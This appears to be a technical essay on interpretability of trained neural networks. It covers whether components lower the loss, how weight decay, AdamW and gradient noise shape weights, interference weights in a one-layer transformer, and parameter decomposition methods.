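These premises concern zero ablation. The slope of the loss is the same for mean ablation if the layer has an output bias trained without weight decay. At a stationary point, the average gradient at the output of such a layer is zero, so a small constant change there has no first-order effect on the loss. Complete removal can still change the loss by different amounts under the two ablations, as the comparison of ablation baselines showed.

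### Slopes and removals in trained networks

Researchers often use slopes to save computation, which provides some evidence on how well slopes predict larger changes in trained models. In activation patching, they replace a component's output with its output on another prompt and rerun the network. Attribution patching instead uses the gradient to estimate the result for every component in one backward pass. If the replacement output is zero and the measured quantity is the loss, the estimate equals the marginal contribution.

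The estimates are often poor. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) attributes the errors to curvature, which a straight-line approximation misses. In its test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. If that pattern is general, the slope may give reasonable estimates for most components and very bad ones for a few.

*AtP* (2024), a study of attribution patching in language models, identifies two causes of error. The first is saturated attention. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in its attention scores makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a token with a small attention weight α gains a large share only after its score rises by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.001, the rise is 6.9, which is far too large for the gradient to predict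 its effect. The second cause is cancellation. A component may help through one route and hurt through another, and these effects may nearly balance for a small change but not for a large one.

Baroni and colleagues expected LayerNorm to be a major source of error in attribution patching as well. They compared its estimates with exact patching on 480 prompts for the indirect-object task, in GPT-2 Small and in their version without LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm didn't make the estimates more accurate, so the errors probably come from other nonlinear steps.

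None of these experiments tests the missing premise directly, because they swap outputs between prompts and mostly measure narrow tasks. A simple direct test would be to multiply one head's output by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and measure the average loss on training text each time. If the loss keeps falling as the multiplier rises, but by less each time, the weight-decay argument is sound for that head. If the curve has a hump, we can't tell from the slope at full strength whether the head helps.

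### Erasers that help and writers that do not

The stationarity result comes from the gradient, so it applies to a component's total effect on the loss, both direct and indirect. A component that never influences the unembedding directly must meet the same condition as one that does.

In the earlier example with a writer, an eraser and a reader, the writer adds x to a shared direction, and x² averages 5. If the eraser removes a fraction g of x, the average loss is 5(1 − g)². If training adjusts only g, with λ = 0.1, g settles at 0.990. The eraser's direct effect is still zero, but its marginal contribution is 0.098, and removing it raises the average loss by almost exactly 5.

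The result is different if training can also adjust the writer. If the writer adds kx instead of x, the loss is 5k²(1 − g)². Strengthening the writer raises the loss as long as the eraser leaves any of x in place. The writer's marginal contribution is then negative, which is impossible at a stationary point unless k is zero. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the writer, leaving less for the eraser to remove, and the only stationary point has both at zero.

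This argument partly answers the objection that an eraser may only be removing output the network never needed. Under ideal training with weight decay, a writer and eraser that merely cancel each other can't last. If both keep their weights, something must benefit from the writer's output before the eraser removes it, or from the part that remains. For GELU-4L, the argument would imply that head L0H2 is useful to some other part of the network, if training used weight decay and came close enough to a stationary point. It would not rule out a hump in the loss curve, so removing the whole circuit could still lower the loss.

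It also would not identify what benefits from L0H2's output. A neuron's marginal contribution is λ‖u‖² whatever the neuron does, so two neurons with equally long output vectors have the same marginal contribution even if one promotes the right token directly and the other only clears space for a later layer. Researchers still have to measure a housekeeping component's direct and indirect effects to find out how it helps.

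## Where the weight-decay argument's assumptions fail

The weight-decay argument assumes that decay acts as a penalty on squared weights, that it applies to every weight, and that training continues until the gradient of the objective is zero. Each assumption fails to some degree in real language models. Some of these failures barely weaken the argument, but others allow a useless weight to stay as large as a useful one.

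### Weights whose size has no effect

Weights are scale-invariant if a normalisation step cancels their overall size. For every positive number c, the loss then satisfies

L(cw) = L(w)

Since the loss doesn't change with c, its derivative with respect to c is zero. At c = 1 this gives

w · ∇L = 0

Rescaling scale-invariant weights does not change the loss, so w · ∇L is always zero. But at a stationary point under weight decay, w · ∇L equals −λ‖w‖², so these weights can be stationary only at w = 0. Their marginal contribution is always zero, even if the network would fail without them.

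These weights don't shrink to nothing in practice, because each training step lengthens them. The gradient g on a batch of text is perpendicular to w, so by Pythagoras' theorem a step of length η‖g‖ adds η²‖g‖² to the squared norm. Weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². The two balance when

‖w‖ = √(η/2λ) · ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the typical length of the gradient. Chiley, Sharapov and colleagues (2019), in *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks*, derived this formula and concluded that weight decay doesn't regularise such weights at all. It only offsets the growth that finite steps cause.

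Under plain gradient descent, the balance depends on how noisy the gradients are. Their length is also inversely proportional to ‖w‖, which turns the square root into a fourth root. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics ...*, give the result for noise of strength σ that is equal in all directions:

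‖w‖ = (ησ²(d − 1)/2λ)^¼

where d is the number of weights. Weights with four times the gradient noise settle at twice the norm, whatever they do for the loss.

Most language models train with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step to roughly the learning rate, however large or small its gradients are. For this method, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, found that a vector of C weights settles at

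‖w‖ = √(ηC/2λ)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, a neuron with 768 input weights settles at a norm of 1.07, or about 0.039 per weight. Kosson and colleagues derived the formula for this norm by assuming a random walk, in which the steps are noise and do not tend to lower the loss, so a norm of 1.07 is not evidence that a neuron is useful.

Once the norm has settled, each step mainly rotates the weight vector. The average angle per step is √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)), where β₁ sets how much of its running average of past gradients the optimiser keeps. With the same settings and a typical β₁ of 0.9, this is about a tenth of a degree. Kosson and colleagues call this steady state rotational equilibrium. Their predictions closely matched the behaviour of the scale-invariant layers in an image classifier and in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they had modified to make its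 neurons scale-invariant.

Instead of using weight decay, they also trained networks by fixing the length of each neuron's weight vector and setting its average rotation directly. On the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, this method and AdamW with weight decay both reached a loss of 3.18 nats, compared with 3.21 for AdamW without it. No neuron's weight vector could shrink under the new method, so the benefit of weight decay in this experiment didn't depend on shrinking useless neurons.

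Decay can also shrink weights that the network needs. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, proved that halving scale-invariant weights quadruples the curvature of the loss in their directions. Strong decay can therefore shrink these weights until ordinary training steps become unstable and the loss spikes. Raising the decay from 0 to 0.5 and then 1 made spikes more frequent in a 187-million-parameter transformer. Small digit-recognition networks behaved similarly, but only with normalisation.

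### Which transformer weights are scale-invariant

LayerNorm and its relatives can make a whole layer's weights scale-invariant, but not one neuron's, because enlarging one neuron's output increases its share of the normalised total. The details depend on where a model places its normalisation steps:

| Weights | Scale-invariant? |
|---|---|
| Query or key matrix of a head that normalises its queries and keys | Exactly |
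| Output matrix of a layer that normalises its output before adding it to the stream | Exactly |
| All the weights that write to the stream, if the embedding and unembedding are separate | Exactly, but only when scaled together |
| One matrix that writes to the stream | Nearly, if it supplies most of the stream's length |
| A single neuron or attention head | No |
| Unembedding, ordinary query and key matrices | No |

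These entries ignore the tiny constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero. The first two also assume no bias before the normalisation.

The third row implies that, in the common design where every layer normalises the stream before reading it, the marginal contributions of everything written to the stream add up to exactly zero. Suppose we multiply the embedding and the output of every head, neuron and output bias by the same factor. The whole stream grows by that factor, each normalisation cancels it, and the loss stays the same. So if strengthening some components would lower the loss, strengthening others must raise it.

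The weight-decay argument, by contrast, concludes that every component with nonzero weights has a positive marginal contribution. If the embedding and unembedding are separate matrices, a transformer of this design can be at a stationary point only if all its decayed writing weights are zero. GPT-2 avoids the contradiction because it uses one matrix for both. That matrix also affects the logits directly, so scaling its weights isn't the same as scaling what it writes to the residual stream.

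Ordinary transformers are thus only partly scale-invariant, but Kosson and colleagues found that weights in an unmodified GPT-2 still often rotated at close to the predicted rate. Li and colleagues found that stronger weight decay produced more loss spikes in transformers with five arrangements of normalisation.

### Norms above the noise level

Weights that aren't scale-invariant can have a gradient that tends to lengthen them. Under plain gradient descent, once the norm has stopped changing on average, the marginal contribution satisfies

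marginal contribution = λ‖w‖² − (η/2) · (average ‖g‖²)

The last term corrects for finite, noisy steps, which the stationarity argument leaves out. If the marginal contribution is zero, the equation reduces to the equilibrium formula for the norm of scale-invariant weights. A norm above this equilibrium value implies a positive marginal contribution, and a norm below it implies a negative one. If the norm is twice the equilibrium value, three quarters of the decay must be balancing a gradient that pushes towards larger weights, and only one quarter is offsetting noise.

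Part of the reasoning about entropy neurons therefore still holds. Stolfo and colleagues singled them out for their unusually long output vectors, which are harder to explain by noise than weights that merely haven't decayed to zero. The inference remains uncertain because noise levels vary between neurons.

### How long decay takes

A weight that never affects the loss, even on individual batches, falls to about 37% of its size after 1/(ηλ) steps, which is about 33,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1.

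The learning rate scales both the decay step and the gradient step, and it usually falls during training. The table shows the fraction of its original size that such a weight keeps under a constant learning rate and under one that falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero.

| Training steps | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 74% | 86% |
| 33,000 | 37% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 22% |
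| 300,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 600,000 | Under 0.0001% | 0.01% |

Kosson's group says the original GPT-2 was trained for about 600,000 steps. At these settings, a run that long would remove nearly all of a weight that never had any effect. Unfinished training is therefore a weak explanation for large useless weights left over from the start of a long run.

It is a better explanation for components that stop being useful partway through training. If a component loses its function halfway through 600,000 steps, three quarters of the total decay has already happened, and its weights end training at 11% of the size they had when it lost its function. If it loses its function after 80% of the steps, they end at 70%. Circuits that fade during training, which a later section discusses, can therefore leave sizeable weights behind.

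Decay strengths also vary widely. In one run, Li and colleagues used a decay of 0.5 and a peak learning rate of 0.001, which gives a timescale of only 2,000 steps. In a translation model that Kosson and colleagues trained, the decay was too weak to have a significant effect before training ended.

A falling learning rate also complicates the comparison with the noise level. The equilibrium norm falls with the learning rate, but Kosson's group found that late in training the weights couldn't shrink fast enough to stay at equilibrium. A neuron in a finished model can therefore have a larger norm than the formula predicts for the final learning rate without being useful. Comparing its norm with those of similar neurons, or with its own norm earlier in training, would be more informative.

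### What AdamW converges to

AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient. Leaving out a correction that matters only early in training, its step is

w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − η · λ · w

where ε is a tiny constant. The method divides the gradient by its typical size but doesn't divide the decay term, so it doesn't minimise the training loss plus a penalty on squared weights.

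At a resting point, m equals the average gradient and v equals the average squared gradient S. Wang and Ning (2026), in *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW*, analysed a version of the method with infinitely small steps. Their resting condition is equivalent to

−w · ∂L/∂w = λ(√S + ε)w²

This is still positive for every nonzero weight, so the central claim of the weight-decay argument holds, but each weight now has its own effective penalty. Suppose λ is 0.1, a weight is 0.1, and its gradient is typically about 0.001 in size. Its marginal contribution is then 0.000001, compared with 0.001 under the simple penalty. Two weights of equal size can have very different marginal contributions if one has larger gradients.

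*Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also finds that AdamW's limit needn't be a stationary point of the loss it is meant to minimise. According to *A Polyak-Ruppert Central Limit Theorem for SA-Adam with Momentum* (2026), the limit depends on how the method rescales the gradients, so it generally differs from the minimum of the penalised loss. If the method instead adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling, it descends on the ordinary penalised loss.

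The result differs again without gradient noise, when every step uses the full dataset. For this case, Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges, it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the plain loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. At that point, each weight either has zero loss gradient or sits at one of these limits. The proof assumes a suitable learning-rate schedule and that AdamW's average of squared gradients has at least as long a memory as its average of gradients.

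Wang and Ning's condition gives the same answer if we ignore ε. Without noise, √S is the size of the gradient, so a weight with a nonzero gradient can rest only at ±1/λ. If λ is 0.1, those values are −10 and 10, far beyond the typical weight of 0.039 calculated above. In this idealised case, nearly all of a language model's weights would have zero gradient and zero marginal contribution.

AdamW may also never settle. Wang and Ning proved that it converges to a single point if the decay is weak enough, the points of zero loss gradient are isolated, the loss has zero curvature in at most one direction at each of them, and some technical conditions hold. With two such directions, it can circle forever, even if the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. The guarantee doesn't apply to networks with ReLU neurons. Their points of zero gradient aren't isolated, because doubling a neuron's input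 weights and bias while halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Such networks may still converge.

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) constructs an even less favourable case. It confines one weight to values between −4 and −2 and gives it a sequence of linear losses whose average is lowest at −4. AdamW converges to −2, the worst allowed value, at any fixed strength of decay. The losses are tailored to AdamW's settings, so this isn't evidence about ordinary training.

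Wang and Ning's results suggest that the damage to the argument is usually limited. Under somewhat weaker conditions, they proved that AdamW eventually stays close to points of zero loss gradient, and that the distance shrinks to zero as the decay gets weaker. Researchers can also compute a marginal contribution, −w · ∇L, directly by averaging the gradient over enough training text, rather than inferring it from the optimiser.

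### Exempt parameters and training without decay

Developers often apply weight decay only to weight matrices and exempt biases and normalisation gains, the learned scales that follow each division. Kosson and colleagues call this common and good practice. At a stationary point, the loss gradient of an exempt parameter is zero, so its marginal contribution is also zero. A bias can therefore supply a constant correction, such as the eraser's average output of −2 in the earlier example, without a weight-decay penalty.

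Exempting normalisation gains from weight decay also weakens the argument for the matrices that read the normalised output. We can then double a normalisation step's gains and biases and halve every matrix that reads its output, and the network computes the same thing with a smaller penalty. Ideal training would keep growing the gains and shrinking the matrices indefinitely, so these matrices have no nonzero stationary point either. But all the neurons in a layer share the same gains, so decay still shrinks a useless neuron's weights relative to those of useful neurons in the layer.

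Some models train without weight decay, including the small Anthropic language model that Turner and colleagues studied. In these models, a weight that never affects the loss has no gradient and keeps its initial value. If a neuron's 768 input weights start with a typical size of 0.02, their norm stays at 0.55, about half the norm that noise alone would maintain under AdamW at the settings above.

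In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are blank in every image, so the weights on those pixels never receive a gradient. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) note in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* that such weights go to zero if and only if training includes weight decay.

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, without weight decay, noisy steps make scale-invariant weights grow without limit. Kosson's group found that GPT-2 training without decay eventually became unstable, at least at reduced numerical precision, so developers have a reason to use decay that is unrelated to removing useless components.

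People training a network may also have a reason to exempt large parts of it from weight decay. When Li and colleagues switched off decay for the MLP layers of their 187-million-parameter transformer, loss spikes became rarer and the training loss was consistently lower. In that model, decay couldn't have removed any useless MLP neurons.

### When gradient noise removes irrelevant weights

Weight decay can remove useless weights, and under some conditions so can the noise from training on small batches. Suppose a network has two weights in a row, w and u, and outputs uwx for an input x whose average square is 1. The target y is unrelated to x, so the best output is zero. Training starts at w = 0.5 and u = 0.3.

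If every step uses the full dataset and the steps are small, w² − u² stays at its starting value of 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 while the product uw shrinks to zero. Training therefore ends with u = 0 and w = 0.4. The first weight, w, still multiplies an irrelevant input, but the second, u, multiplies the result by zero. Both gradients are then zero, so without decay w stays at 0.4.

With small batches, let z be the batch average of (uwx − y)x. A step then changes w by −ηzu and u by −ηzw, which gives

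new (w² − u²) = (1 − η²z²) · old (w² − u²)

Because y varies, z is rarely exactly zero for a given batch, even after uw has reached zero. The difference w² − u² therefore keeps shrinking while the loss keeps pulling the product towards zero, so both weights shrink to zero. If xy has a variance of 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, the difference halves in about 6,900 steps with one example per batch, or about 220,000 steps with 32.

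Beneventano and colleagues proved a more general version for networks with no nonlinear functions and a squared-error loss, in which the irrelevant inputs must be uncorrelated with the relevant ones. On average, a step multiplies a first-layer weight on an irrelevant input by

1 − η · a · (average x²) − (η²/2b) · a²c²

where b is the batch size, a measures how strongly later layers use the neuron's output, and c depends on the distribution of the input. Full-batch training lacks the last term. In both cases the shrinking stops if later layers stop using the neuron before the weight reaches zero.

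Their proof that small batches succeed where full batches usually fail is narrower, covering only networks in which each input has its own separate chain of weights. It also requires noisy labels or a target that the network can't fit exactly, so that the weights keep moving after the average loss has stopped falling. For a two-layer network of this kind with ten irrelevant inputs, full-batch training has less than a 0.1% chance of clearing all ten first-layer weights. Experiments with ReLU networks on artificial data and digit images showed the same contrast between small and full batches.

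The two-weight example also describes the writer and eraser from earlier sections. Let w be how strongly the writer adds x to the stream, and u the fraction that the eraser leaves in place. Full-batch training without decay ends with a writer of strength 0.4 and an eraser that cancels all of it, so together they have no effect on the loss. Noise from small batches would shrink the writer to zero. Language models should have plenty of this noise, since no model can predict text perfectly.

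AdamW interferes with this process. Under plain gradient descent, the noisy steps in w are proportional to u and those in u are proportional to w, so the noise shrinks with the weights. AdamW rescales every step to about the learning rate, so the noise stays strong and can keep both weights at the level of a random walk.

*Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) finds that gradient noise and weight decay work together under Adam and AdamW. Its theorems concern a simplified classification problem in which each input combines a useful feature with irrelevant noise. With small batches, gradient noise slows the network's fitting of the irrelevant part, and suitable weight decay suppresses what remains. With large batches, both optimizers end with poor test error even with well-chosen decay.

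## Weights that raise the loss because features share directions

Weight decay and gradient noise act on a network's stored weights. A network also has virtual weights, which are the effective connections between endpoints such as an input token and an output logit, and which it doesn't store separately. When features share directions, strengthening one virtual weight changes others. Some of the resulting connections are irrelevant or harmful, and researchers at Anthropic call these interference weights.

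### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream carries three features in these directions:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.6, 0.8)

An output should be 1 when A is active and 0 otherwise. It reads the stream through a vector r = (r₁, r₂), so its virtual weights from the three features are

from A: r₁

from B: r₂

from C: 0.6r₁ + 0.8r₂

Only two numbers set the three connections. Raising the wanted weight from A by 1 raises the unwanted weight from C by 0.6. A negative r₂ can cancel this increase but creates an unwanted weight from B.

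Suppose exactly one feature is active at a time, each a third of the time, and the loss is the squared error. We keep the three directions fixed, as if other outputs also relied on them. The loss is lowest at r = (0.82, −0.24), where it is 0.06. The virtual weights are then 0.82 from A, −0.24 from B and 0.30 from C. If we could delete only the connection from C, the loss would fall to 0.03. Deleting only the connection from B would lower it to 0.041. So two of the three connections raise the loss, even though training has reached the best possible r.

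Weight decay doesn't solve this. With λ = 0.1, the weight from C shrinks by 7%, to 0.28, while the useful weight from A shrinks by 12%. Decay acts on r₁ and r₂, and no penalty on those two numbers can affect only the connection from C.

Sharing directions isn't always harmful, though. When B and C are active together, their unwanted effects nearly cancel, and the output is 0.06. Without the connection from C, the output would be −0.24, so the connection helps on these inputs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference between strongly correlated features can reinforce the signal, and that weight decay in a narrow network favours such arrangements because they need smaller weights. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) therefore measures interference by how features are used as well as by how much their directions overlap.

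### Anthropic's toy model

Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in networks small enough that they knew which connections the task required. Their first network represented 100 features in 20 dimensions and had to reproduce its input. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, the task required only 100, one from each feature to itself.

They considered two definitions of interference. The first treats each virtual weight as an ideal weight plus a disturbance. The second counts a weight as interference if the network doesn't need it, judged by deleting the weight and measuring the change in loss. They mostly used the second.

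When the group trained the network twice from different random starts, the wanted weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Longer training made the wanted weights agree perfectly across the two runs. The interference weights became more structured but still differed between runs, so unfinished training doesn't fully explain them.

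In the first network, ignoring small weights could filter out most of the interference. A second network represented 128 features in 16 dimensions and had to compute a random set of connections between them. The weights its task required and the ones it didn't were similar in size, so size no longer reliably distinguished them.

Olah and colleagues say that interference weights would go away if one could train the virtual weights directly. They add several qualifications, including that the larger network might learn new connections that the smaller one had no room for. They also describe the note as preliminary.

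Deleting one weight at a time ignores interactions between weights. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the second network with its input matrix frozen and learned a ranking of all its virtual weights. They then set all but the top-ranked weights to zero. With the right number of weights kept, the loss was lower than in the trained network, so the deleted weights were harmful as a group, not just individually.

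### Expanding a one-layer transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and 2.9 million parameters in total. It has no normalisation, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

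Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the group trained a transcoder, a wider substitute for the MLP with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. A correction term made up for the transcoder's errors, so the expanded model reproduced the original's output exactly. Its inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and its virtual weights fall into six families:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
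|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, directly | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to MLP features, directly | 21.0 million |
| MLP features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits, through the four heads | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to MLP features, through the four heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs, setting where each head attends | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

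### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It is an estimate of the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that feeds a single logit, it is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s² · p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the source (1 if the source is a token that is present) and p is the probability that the model gives the target token. Suppose w is 2. Each time the source token occurs, the weight adds 0.32 to this average if the target has a probability of 0.2, but only 0.002 if the target has a probability of 0.001. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active.

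Helpfulness is the weight's loss contribution. For the same kind of weight, the change in loss at one position is

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if the target is the correct next token, otherwise 0)

and helpfulness is the average of this over the data. For a positive weight, the first term is the harm from taking probability away from other tokens, and the second is the benefit when the target turns out to be right.

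### From "IN" to "utions"

The group's main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE in capitals. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three main paths ranks "E" first. The top prediction is "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so the second term of the formula is always zero, and the first is negative every time "IN" occurs. With a weight of 2 and a probability of 0.001, for example, deleting the connection would lower the loss by about 0.0009 nats at each occurrence. The sign of this effect follows from the formula, so we know without a statistical estimate that the weight is harmful on the training data. The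 result also doesn't depend on the transcoder, because the connection runs directly from one token to another.

The harm is small because other paths lower the score of "utions". The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the group ranked these weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" fell from the top and plausible continuations in capitals took its place, with "T" first and "E" second.

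A feature's largest weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature for Chinese text, they point to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another feature, which responds to French word endings, has large weights to Arabic-script tokens. Ranking by effectiveness moves those weights down, but some of the most harmful weights remain mixed in with the helpful ones.

### How many virtual weights are harmful

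Turner's group measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen virtual weights. Of these, 47.6% helped on average, 12.7% were dead, and the remaining 40% or so had a negative average. Some weights may be misclassified, because a weight with no real effect is equally likely to get a positive or negative estimate. The group therefore gave each weight a 95% confidence interval. Tens of percent of the weights still counted as helpful when the group required the interval to exclude zero.

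Helpful weights also have much larger effects. The positive scores in the sample add up to 0.000144 nats and the negative ones to 0.0000112, a ratio of about 13 to 1. Scaled up to all 331 million weights, these sums would be about 6.1 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm. These totals are rough, because the effects of separate weights aren't additive and noise in the estimates inflates both sums. But they suggest that interference raises this model's loss far more than the tiny harm from any single weight would imply.

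The group also took a sample of 1,111 weights that included more of the extremes. The least effective weights barely affected the loss. In the middle range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Removing weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective, had these results on text the model had not seen:

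| Virtual weights kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

Removing 70% of the model's virtual weights raised its loss by about 0.01 nats. Keeping only 1% of them, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, badly damaged its predictions.

One of the group's examples shows why scores for single connections must be interpreted carefully. A feature that responds to line breaks receives large position signals by two routes, one direct and one through attention. The signals almost cancel, leaving a small, roughly constant input. Deleting one route would disturb the feature much more than deleting both, as with the writer and eraser in the earlier example.

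The training setup also leaves unclear how much of the measured harm would remain in a fully trained model. The model trained without weight decay, although the procedure did include a step that normalised the weights. Its loss was still falling when training stopped after 11,933 steps, so a longer run might have weakened some harmful connections. Interference can still occur without either limitation, since the three-feature example has it at the exact minimum, with or without weight decay.

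### Training never sets a virtual weight directly

A defender of the view that every surviving component lowers the loss can reply that training couldn't have removed a virtual weight on its own. Gradient descent adjusts the matrices, and each matrix affects many virtual weights at once. Turner and colleagues likewise note, when comparing their work with ordinary pruning, that deleting one virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original parameters. For example, the embedding of "IN" has 256 numbers, which help set 4,096 logits through the direct path alone. No change to those numbers could remove the connection to "utions" and leave all the others as they are.

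We can test this reply on the three-feature example, where we know the loss after every possible removal. With nothing removed, the loss is 0.060.

| What we remove | Loss afterwards | Loss contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight from A | 0.383 | +0.323 |
| Virtual weight from B | 0.041 | −0.019 |
| Virtual weight from C | 0.030 | −0.030 |
| Stored number r₁ | 0.365 | +0.305 |
| Stored number r₂ | 0.091 | +0.031 |
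| The part of r that points along C | 0.120 | +0.060 |
| All of r | 0.333 | +0.273 |

Two virtual weights raise the loss, but both stored numbers lower it, and so does r as a whole. The contrast is clearest in the third and sixth rows, where both removals stop C from influencing the output. Deleting the virtual weight halves the loss, while editing r doubles it, because the edit also weakens the connection from A and strengthens the unwanted one from B.

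The gradients explain how training can stop with harmful connections in place. At the minimum, the slope of the loss is −0.12 for the virtual weight from A, −0.16 for B and +0.20 for C. None is zero, so changing any of the three separately would lower the loss. But the slope for r₁ combines them according to the features' first coordinates, and the slope for r₂ according to their second:

slope for r₁ = −0.12 + 0.6 · 0.20 = 0

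slope for r₂ = −0.16 + 0.8 · 0.20 = 0

The pressures on the three connections cancel, and neither stored number moves.

The reply therefore succeeds against the reading that harmful virtual weights show training failed to remove a part it could have removed. These weights also give us no reason to expect that whole attention heads or neurons raise the loss. Unlike a virtual weight, an erasing head has its own matrices, which training can shrink.

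The "IN" to "utions" connection is still part of what the network computes, and it makes the predictions worse whenever it has an effect. A wider network could avoid that harm by giving the features more room. The connection's loss contribution measures part of the harm from making features share directions, while that of the matrix measures whether the network is better off with all the connections in the matrix taken together.

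The reply also assumes that every stored piece helps on balance, which Turner's group didn't measure. The 13-to-1 ratio suggests that the matrices are useful overall, but an individual piece, such as the embedding of a rare token, could still do more harm than good. One could check this by deleting each token's entire direct contribution to the logits and measuring the loss. We can't assume that every deletion would raise the loss in a model that was still improving when training stopped.

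The choice of endpoints for the virtual weights also affects the result. Turner and colleagues point out that the same model can have many important connections when described in one set of features and few in another. For example, describing tokens by language or part of speech might replace thousands of token-to-token weights with a few general rules. The 47.6% figure is therefore specific to this description of the model.

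### Finding units by what can be ablated

Parameter decomposition tries to discover a network's units instead of choosing them in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share directions.

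An additional network predicts a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent on every input. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can take any strength from zero to full. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importances together, so that the altered network still gives the original output while the importances stay as low as possible. This method, SPD, recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks.

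Random ablations rarely include the most damaging combinations, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a search for values of r that change the output as much as possible. They applied this method, VPD, to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 were important at each token position.

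The objection to virtual weights applies only partly to the subcomponents this method finds. They are pieces of the stored matrices, so someone could remove one at every token position by editing the original network. But the method ablates different subcomponents at each position, which amounts to using a different weight matrix for every token, and training couldn't have produced that network either.

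A harmful subcomponent can still count as causally important, because VPD uses KL divergence to compare the altered network's predictions with the original network's. In this respect, causal importance resembles effectiveness.

### How the ablation rule shapes the answer

Parameter decomposition uses a rule about ablation, rather than the researcher's choice, to define its units, and that rule partly determines which pieces look important. VPD requires that every combination of ablations among the unimportant pieces preserve the output, not just the removal of all of them at once. Bushnaq and colleagues consider two components that push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Their rule counts both as important, whereas a rule that tested only joint removal might count neither.

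The earlier writer and eraser give a different result. As long as the eraser works at full strength, the writer's strength doesn't affect the output. Under the rule, the eraser would therefore count as important and the writer as unimportant. This reasonably describes which piece the output depends on, but it leaves out that the network would do equally well if both were removed.

A second choice is how hard to search for damaging combinations. Suppose 1,000 unimportant subcomponents each shift a logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. The shifts cancel when all the subcomponents are present, but if a search removes the 500 that push down, the logit rises by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues recognise that interference noise can make a strict test fail in this way, even when the decomposition seems sensible. They conclude that such "inactive" circuits do contribute slightly to the computation,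 but leaving them out of a description is usually worth it.

Their own decomposition is fairly sensitive to the strength of the search. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can wreck the output.

The method also puts whatever the subcomponents fail to capture into a leftover matrix, whose importance it defines as zero. Leaving out the matrix raised the loss on held-out text from 2.71 to 2.72 nats, so it is slightly useful despite its assigned importance of zero. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance at each position raised the loss to 2.94.

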